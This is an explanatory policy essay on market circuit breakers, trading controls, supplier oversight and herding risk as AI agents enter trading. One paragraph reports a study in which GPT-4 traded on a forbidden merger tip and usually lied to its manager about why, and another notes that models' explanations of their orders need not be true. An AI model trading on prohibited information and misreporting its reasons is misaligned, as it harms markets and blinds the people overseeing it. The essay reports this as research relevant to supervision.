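The bands were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held. With many of those shares paused, arbitrageurs couldn't tell what a fund was worth or hedge a purchase of it, so they stayed away. Pausing shares individually can therefore deter buyers who rely on the links between prices.

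America also halts trading across the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it ends for the day. The index triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020 but never reached the 13% level.

### China's four days

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On the first day the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the same thing happened in the morning, and the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

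In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described how traders who fear being locked in by a trading halt could sell before it, bringing the halt closer. This is often called the magnet effect.

Suppose the index is down 6% and trading will end for the day if the fall reaches 7%. A fund has to raise cash today, and failing to do so would cost it 3 per share. It estimates a 40% chance of a closure. Selling quickly would get it 0.50 less per share than selling gradually through the afternoon. Waiting would cost 0.4 × 3 = 1.20 per share on average, so the fund sells quickly, although it has no opinion about what the shares are worth. If many funds do the same, the closure becomes nearly certain. With a five-minute halt instead, being caught might cost 0.05 per share, so waiting would cost only 0.02 on average and no fund would rush.

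China's thresholds made this worse, because after the first pause the market was only two percentage points from closing for the day, compared with 13 points in America. Chinese shares had also been so volatile in 2015 that a move of 5% was not rare. But prices might have dropped almost as far on those two days without the rule, because the currency was falling and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire that week.

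Better evidence for the magnet effect comes from American money market funds. A rule adopted in 2014 allowed certain funds to charge for withdrawals or block them once their easily sold assets fell below 30% of the total. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (2021), Lei Li and colleagues found that in March 2020 investors withdrew money faster from funds that were closer to the threshold. The SEC removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions in 2023. The theory applies only when people see a halt coming and stand to lose a lot if it catches them, and both were true for these investors. The 2010 pause in Chicago was short, and hardly anyone can have seen it coming during a half-second drop.

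### A halt for AI traders

Project Logos, the Bank of England's work on simulated markets, aims to show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that it could also explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also mentioned building public policy goals into what the agents pursue. She offered these as questions for research and proposed no rule.

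Existing circuit breakers already stop AI traders along with everyone else. A new one would have to add something, perhaps by responding to signs that appear before prices fall, such as many firms' agents suddenly placing the same kind of order. To use that signal, a supervisor would need to know which orders come from agents. Goldstein complains that researchers have no data on who uses which algorithm, which suggests that supervisors are far from being able to do this.

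Stopping only the AI traders could also do harm. If they post most of the offers to buy, stopping them would empty the order book, much as happened in 2010 when trading firms' own safeguards made them all stop trading at once. A halt for AI is more likely to work if, like the pause in Chicago, it stops trading for everyone but lets people keep placing orders. AI traders that learn by trial and error might also learn to sell ahead of any halt they can predict, so the simulations used to train them should include the halt.

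### Pausing a market that has no exchange

An exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers. In other markets, a halt would work only if someone controlled a point that every deal must pass through.

On a large online marketplace, the platform can impose a price band by refusing any price far below an item's recent average. One evening in December 2014, a fault in repricing software cut the prices of thousands of items on Amazon's British site to a penny for about an hour. Shoppers rushed to buy, and small sellers lost stock that shipped before anyone could intervene. Amazon said it had cancelled most of the orders, but a price band would have stopped the sales at the start. Amazon now deactivates listings whose prices look like errors, which is effectively a price band. A shop that sells only through its own website has to set its own limits.

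Electricity has a central operator too, but people go on using power when trading stops. In June 2022, very high wholesale prices in eastern Australia triggered a rule that capped them at A$300 per megawatt-hour. Many generators were paying more than that for fuel, so they withdrew their supply. On 15 June the market operator suspended the market in every region, for the first time, and told generators when to run. It lifted the suspension nine days later. So trading in such a market can be halted only if the operator can direct supply itself until it resumes.

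Bank deposits all move through the payment system, which governments have closed before. On 6 March 1933 President Roosevelt shut every bank in the United States. Banks began to reopen a week later, and by the end of the month people had brought back about two thirds of the cash they had hoarded, according to William Silber's *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (2009). The closure worked because it covered the whole country and gave examiners a week to identify which banks were sound enough to reopen.

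In the weeks before the national bank holiday of March 1933, Michigan closed its banks on 14 February, and depositors in other states hurried to withdraw their money in case their own governor did the same. An AI agent managing a company's cash would see that risk sooner than people did then, and could act on it in seconds.

Where households' agents buy from thousands of separate shops, insurers and energy suppliers, there is no central point at which trading can be paused. The closest equivalent is the small group of companies that supply the AI models and the computing they run on. One of them could pause a faulty model for all its customers at once, but this would also cut off firms whose agents were working properly.

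| Rule | Failure it addresses | What it needs | Where it would transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch auction | Speed races over public news | Several rivals with the same information, and enough orders in each batch | Event tickets, if the performer accepts market prices; shopping by AI agents |
| Batched draw | Races for goods priced too low | Identity checks, and cancelled places going back into the draw | Public appointments, restaurant tables, tickets kept cheap on purpose |
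| Asymmetric speed bump | Sniping of outdated offers | Offers that bind, and a delay longer than the gap in information | Betting and prediction markets; notice periods for large deposits |
| Price band with a short pause | Flash crashes and pricing errors | A recent price to compare with, and an operator who can refuse trades | Online marketplaces; electricity, if the band stays above generators' costs |
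| Long halt | Runs and panics | Control over every transaction, and a way to fix the cause before reopening | Bank deposits, in an emergency and for all banks at once |

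## Rules for firms and supervision of the whole system

Batch auctions and circuit breakers require a market operator. Where there is none, governments can still require each firm to control its own software, and can assign a supervisor to find risks that no firm can see on its own. Financial regulators have years of experience with both approaches, and the EU has copied some of the financial rules for firms into its energy market.

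### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange launched a programme for small investors' orders, for which Knight had written new code for its router, the software that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

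The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signaled to this function that an order was complete, without retesting the function. So when 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, it kept buying and selling long after the exchanges had filled them.

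Knight traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions. The share prices of 37 companies moved by over 10% while Knight made more than half of the trades in them.

An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which spread the fault to them.

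Knight did have a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but nothing connected the limit to the router. The firm's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have cut in after about one second. In proportion, the loss would have been about $140,000. (In practice Knight would have needed a higher limit, because the account also held shares from its ordinary business.)

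### Limits, tests and kill switches

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires a broker that sends orders to an exchange to have automatic checks that block mistaken orders and stop the firm from exceeding a preset capital limit. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

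The EU's rules for algorithmic trading under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, have applied since January 2018 and are more detailed. The table compares the main controls with what happened at Knight.

| Control | What firms must do | What it could have done at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Order checks (US and EU) | Block orders with abnormal prices or sizes; in the US, also duplicates | The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a size limit would have missed the error, but a check for duplicates would have caught it |
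| Exposure limits (US and EU) | Stop sending orders once the firm's risk passes a preset amount | Ended the episode within seconds or minutes |
| Testing (EU) | Try new software away from the live market, and check that systems can handle twice their recent peak of messages | Probably little, since the new code worked and the fault was on a server that lacked it |
| Alerts (EU) | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds | Told staff at once that something was wrong, though not what |
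| Kill switch (EU) | Be able to cancel all of the firm's outstanding orders immediately | Ended the episode as soon as somebody decided to use it |

A kill switch cancels orders but does not reverse trades, so Knight would have kept whatever it had already bought. The switch also depends on someone deciding quickly to use it, and Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

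Warnings are a poor substitute for limits that block an order. When a Citigroup trader entered a $444 billion order in 2022, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let $189 billion through to a program that began selling. The trader had seen a pop-up with 711 warnings, but he could read only the first 18 lines without scrolling and could dismiss all the warnings at once. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024.

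Order limits should work well for AI agents, because a limit blocks a bad order whatever made the agent place it. Testing is harder. A fixed program will behave as it did in the test, but a rented language model may not. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, gives one reason in its draft guidance for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026, consultation draft). Suppliers may change the model behind a product without adequate notice, and going back to the old version can be impossible. EU firms must retest a trading program after a substantial update, but they can't do so if they don't know about the update.

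Kill switches can also do harm if firms set them to trip at the same point. Suppose ten market makers each post a tenth of the offers to buy a share. If all ten stop trading when the price falls 5%, no offers remain. If their thresholds run from 3% to 12% in steps of one point, a 5% fall stops only three of them. In May 2010 many firms' safeguards tripped together, although no regulator had told the firms where to set them.

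The SEC could enforce its rule because every order reaches an exchange through a broker, which the SEC can fine. When an AI agent shops for a household, the nearest equivalent to the broker is the card company, which can refuse any payment above a limit set by the owner. The card company has a reason to do so because it often bears the cost of disputed payments. A firm whose agents sell through its own website has no such gatekeeper, and only the firm would notice a missing limit before its customers did.

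### The same duties in energy trading

Since 2011 an EU regulation known as REMIT has banned insider dealing and manipulation in wholesale power and gas. A reform that took effect in May 2024 added duties much like those in MiFID II for firms that trade by algorithm. A firm must test and monitor its programs, set trading limits, guard against mistaken orders and plan for a breakdown. It also has to tell its national energy regulator and ACER, the EU's energy agency, that it trades by algorithm. The regulator can ask for a description of the firm's strategies and limits.

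An accident in Finland shows why a limit could matter in this market. In November 2023 a Norwegian firm mistakenly offered to sell about 5,800 megawatts, around half of Finland's demand, in the auction for the next day's electricity. The price dropped to −€500 per megawatt-hour, the lowest the auction allows. The batch auction did not prevent this because it simply matched the mistaken order. A cap on order size, tied to what the firm could plausibly deliver, would have blocked the order. The new duties would cover a case like this only if a program had set the order.

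Little is known about the reform's effects. Errors on this scale are so rare that two and a half years of data cannot show whether they have become rarer. The effect on energy prices is also hard to measure, because fuel costs and the weather move them far more than any trading rule does. Regulators now have a list of algorithmic traders because firms must notify them, but the list does not record whether two firms rent the same software.

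The transfer was comparatively easy because every EU country already had an energy regulator, and traders had been reporting their orders and trades to ACER since 2015. A government that wanted similar duties for online shops or freight companies would first have to create both a supervisor and the records.

### Equal access to information

Some of the oldest rules in finance concern access to information. Since 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure in the United States has required a company that deliberately gives important news to analysts or investors to release it to the public at the same time. Insider-dealing law punishes people who trade on certain secrets.

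These rules restrict trading on secret information, but not trading on a better understanding of public information. Suppose a company's finance director tells one fund about the company's losses the day before they are published, and another fund's software finds them in a 200-page filing two seconds after publication. A market maker loses the same amount trading with either fund, but only the first fund has broken the law.

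The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a printing firm, deduced the targets of takeover bids from documents that omitted their names, and bought the targets' shares. The court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold to him, rejecting the idea that anyone who knows more than the market must disclose what they know or not trade. Later rules would prohibit his trades because he misused confidential documents, but the general principle still holds. The EU's market abuse rules also treat research based on public data as legitimate, which fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument for rewarding such research.

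Disclosure rules make firms start the race together but do not end it. In the sniping model, investors paid the same spread whether one firm or nine could read the news quickly.

One case suggests that a short head start can change little. Until 2013, Thomson Reuters sold high-speed traders the results of the University of Michigan's consumer confidence survey two seconds before its other paying customers received them. It stopped after New York's attorney general intervened. Grace Xing Hu, Jun Pan and Jiang Wang found in *Early Peek Advantage?* (2017) that prices had fully adjusted within 200 milliseconds of the early release, so people who traded after the two seconds paid a fair price. The fast traders profited at the expense of people whose outdated offers they accepted during those 200 milliseconds.

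Companies can help slow readers by publishing when the market is closed, as many already do with their results. Everyone then has hours to read what they publish, so a language model that takes a minute does almost as well as one that takes a second.

AI agents might also make insider dealing harder to police. In Apollo Research's *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio and received a merger tip that it knew it was not allowed to use. It traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs, and usually gave its manager a false reason. The model is old and the scenario was built to put it under pressure, so the rate is weak evidence about current systems. But a firm that checked only the agent's explanations would usually have missed the offence.

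Outside finance, the people harmed when information is withheld usually have to enforce disclosure rules themselves. Many American states require home sellers to disclose known defects, and a buyer who finds a hidden one can sue. This helps an instant buyer if the seller concealed a leaking roof, but not if the seller never noticed the leak. REMIT goes further by requiring energy companies to publish information such as power plant outages, which a regulator can check against the plants' output.

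### Records and identity

A supervisor can do very little about any of these failures without knowing who did what, and the necessary records can take years to build. In 2012, two years after the flash crash, the SEC required the creation of the consolidated audit trail, the American database of trading orders. The industry spent about a decade building it, and running it has cost over $200 million a year.

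Since 2018, European order records, unlike American ones, have had to include a code for the program that decided on the trade and another for the program that carried it out. Supervisors can use these codes to find every order from one firm's program, but not to tell whether the program follows fixed rules, learns by trial and error or runs on a rented language model. Adding the name of the underlying model would be a small change to an existing form, and would supply part of the data that Goldstein says researchers lack.

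Reed and colleagues point out that a language model asked why it placed an order will write a plausible account that need not be true. They also argue that the firm using an agent often can't know its risks. The developer may keep them confidential or be unaware of them, or its product may fail only in combination with another company's software. They propose dividing responsibility among the companies in the supply chain according to what each knew and controlled, while leaving most of it with the firm that uses the agent. Microsoft, one of the suppliers this would affect, funded the research.

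In markets without an exchange, the first problem is finding out whether the other side is an AI agent and, if so, whose. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information such as its developer and any incidents it has been involved in. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent carry a signed token proving who it acts for and what it may do, built on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A supplier that received an order for 10,000 heaters could then check that the agent's owner had allowed it to spend that much.

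In Anthropic's office market, people whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices. If a buyer's identifier named the model, a seller who read it would know when to hold out for more. So it would be safer to show the other side only the owner and the spending limit, and keep the model's name for a supervisor or a court.

Payment companies seem the most likely enforcers, because they can refuse agents that do not identify themselves. In October 2025, Visa published a system that lets shops recognise approved shopping agents. But payment companies mainly want to prevent fraud, and they have no particular reason to count how many agents share a model.

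The law can also encourage identification by deciding who pays for mistakes. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracts, under which the owner of an automated system must honour its deals unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in a way the owner did not intend. Under this rule, a shopper who bought a stack of laptops priced at a penny could not enforce the sale, while an ordinary customer who got a 10% discount by mistake would probably keep it. Owners who know that their agent's deals bind them have a reason to set limits on it, even without a regulator checking.

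### Suppliers that everyone shares

None of the rules so far stops thousands of firms from depending on the same few suppliers. Financial supervisors have traditionally dealt with this by making each bank responsible for its own contractors, so nobody is responsible for the overall risk when all the banks use the same one.

Britain now has a second layer of oversight, for companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury can designate such a company as a critical third party through public regulations. It usually does so on regulators' advice but can act without it, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). The first four companies, the British or European arms of Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses, came under oversight on 13 July 2026. They must manage risks to their critical services and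 keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

The Treasury designated five more firms on 17 November, among them BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine designated firms is mainly a developer of AI models. Google and Microsoft sell access to such models, but the regulators oversee only specific services, not the whole company. A week later the regulators began consulting on how to recover the cost of this oversight, with replies due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

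The EU's version is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force since January 2025. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how they would leave a supplier. European supervisors used those registers to choose 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, again with no specialist AI developer among them. Supervisors can inspect these suppliers and fine those that refuse to cooperate up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control this gives supervisors when the list includes European subsidiaries of American companies.

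The strongest sanctions in both regimes are hard to use. British regulators can bar a critical supplier from serving financial firms, and EU authorities can, as a last resort, make firms suspend their use of one. But a supplier counts as critical because losing it suddenly would do great damage, so a ban would cause the disruption the regime exists to prevent. Regulators will probably rely on inspection and publicity instead.

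Firms' plans for leaving a supplier can also fail if too many of them choose the same replacement. Suppose ten banks use supplier A, and each plans to switch to supplier B if A fails. If B has spare capacity for only two of them, the other eight plans will fail. Each plan looks sound to the bank's own supervisor, and only someone who can see all ten would notice the problem.

Where no supervisor can see which firms rely on the same suppliers, insurers may come closest to doing so. A company that insures hundreds of firms against outages has to pay all those that share a supplier when that supplier goes down. It therefore has a reason to ask each customer which suppliers it uses, and to charge more or limit its cover when too many name the same one. This mainly protects the insurer, and helps customers only to the extent that higher prices lead them to rely less on shared suppliers.

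### Testing for herding and requiring variety

Ordinary stress tests check whether each bank could survive a shock, but a herding test has to add up what all firms would do. The Bank of England tried this without AI in 2023 and 2024. It gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same severe scenario, then asked them to respond again in light of the others' reactions. The exercise showed that some funds were counting on loans that the banks did not plan to make.

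A version for AI could give the same documents, including a false one, to every large firm's agents and record their orders in a simulated market. A supervisor could use those orders to estimate r, the average correlation between firms. If r is 0.5, which is about what Ross and colleagues measured in trading decisions, 20 firms offer about as much variety as two independent ones. If r is 0.1, they offer about as much as seven. The Bank plans tests of this kind through Project Logos. No firm could run them alone because each sees only its own agents. Academics can rent the same public models, as Ross and colleagues did, but they don't have the instructions and data that firms add.

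If a test found that the firms were dangerously alike, a supervisor that ordered them to use different models would have to tell some banks to use a worse one, and those banks' customers would bear the extra mistakes. The order might also add little variety, because models from different families make many of the same mistakes.

A supervisor could use a less crude rule, a charge that requires more capital from firms that rely on the most popular model for important decisions. Each firm gets the full benefit of that model but bears only a small part of the danger created when everybody uses it. The charge would be hard to set, since nobody yet knows how much damage a given amount of similarity between firms' models does.

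Varying how firms react seems more promising than varying what they believe. In Kohli's simulation, measures such as giving clients different selling thresholds reduced extreme falls far more than adding providers did. Supervisors can also check a firm's selling threshold more easily than its opinions. But the simulation contained no language models, so it is weak support for a rule.

Financial regulation has sometimes worked against stability. In *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), Jón Daníelsson and colleagues objected to rules that tie banks' capital to a statistical measure of their risk. Suppose ten banks each hold £10 billion of the same bonds, and a rule meant to make each bank safer caps its holding multiplied by the bonds' volatility. If all ten are at the cap and volatility doubles, each has to sell £5 billion of bonds to comply, and £50 billion reaches the market at once.

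### Acting now or waiting

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* summarises. The Bank of England rejected the criticism in April. Breeden wrote to the committee that the Bank was running simulations and would test for herding that could amplify a sell-off, Bruce reported for Reuters. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, gave the Bank some credit but called the Treasury's "apparent inertia" perplexing. The Treasury has since designated the cloud companies, about half of what the committee asked for.

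International bodies have mostly offered advice. In August, Bailey (2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*) warned that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly fall. He also called for coordinated protocols for releasing the most advanced AI models, which many countries lack (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*). In October, the FSB released the final version of its guidance, a set of 12 practices for financial firms (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

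Four of the practices in the consultation draft concern how a firm's board and managers govern AI. Six cover the stages of a single use of AI, from the first risk assessment, through the choice of model and data, to testing and human oversight. The last two cover cyber security and outside suppliers. All 12 are voluntary. The draft identifies herding by firms that share models as a danger, but its practices cover concentration only within each firm's own business, so a bank could follow all of them and still use the same model as every other bank.

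In June 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew 14 proposed rules, including one from 2023 on the use of predictive technology with customers. It would have required brokers and investment advisers who used such technology to remove or neutralise any conflict that put the firm's interests first. A typical target would have been an app that nudged people to trade more because the firm earned money on each trade. Critics objected that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it made the proposal, had warned that widespread reliance on one model could cause a financial crisis. The proposal dealt with conflicts of interest, however, so its withdrawal did not remove any protection against such a crisis.

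People who want early rules can point to how long rules take to put in place. Parliament gave British regulators powers over critical suppliers in 2023, but three years passed before they oversaw any. If the use of agents in trading grows as quickly as it has in office work, rules that regulators begin writing after the first serious failure will take effect long after it. Record-keeping rules have another reason to come early, because nobody can later recover order records that firms never kept.

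The case against prescriptive rules is partly about cost. GFMA (2026), an association of large financial firms, told the FSB that authorities should not turn the FSB's practices into prescriptive requirements, and welcomed its point that failing to adopt AI also carries risks. GFMA's members would pay for such requirements, so its objection is unsurprising, but fraud detection is a fair example of what firms could lose by delaying AI adoption.

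Detailed rules may also make firms more alike. Suppose it costs £2 million a year to document, test and validate an AI system to the required standard. A bank with an income of £1 billion spends 0.2% of it and builds its own system. A lender with an income of £20 million would have to spend 10%, so it and the other small lenders rent a system that a supplier has already had approved. The rule would then make each firm's system somewhat safer but give many firms the same flaws.

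This objection is much weaker against exposure limits and order records, which let a firm choose any model. A limit only has to be connected to the system that sends the orders, and Knight's was not.
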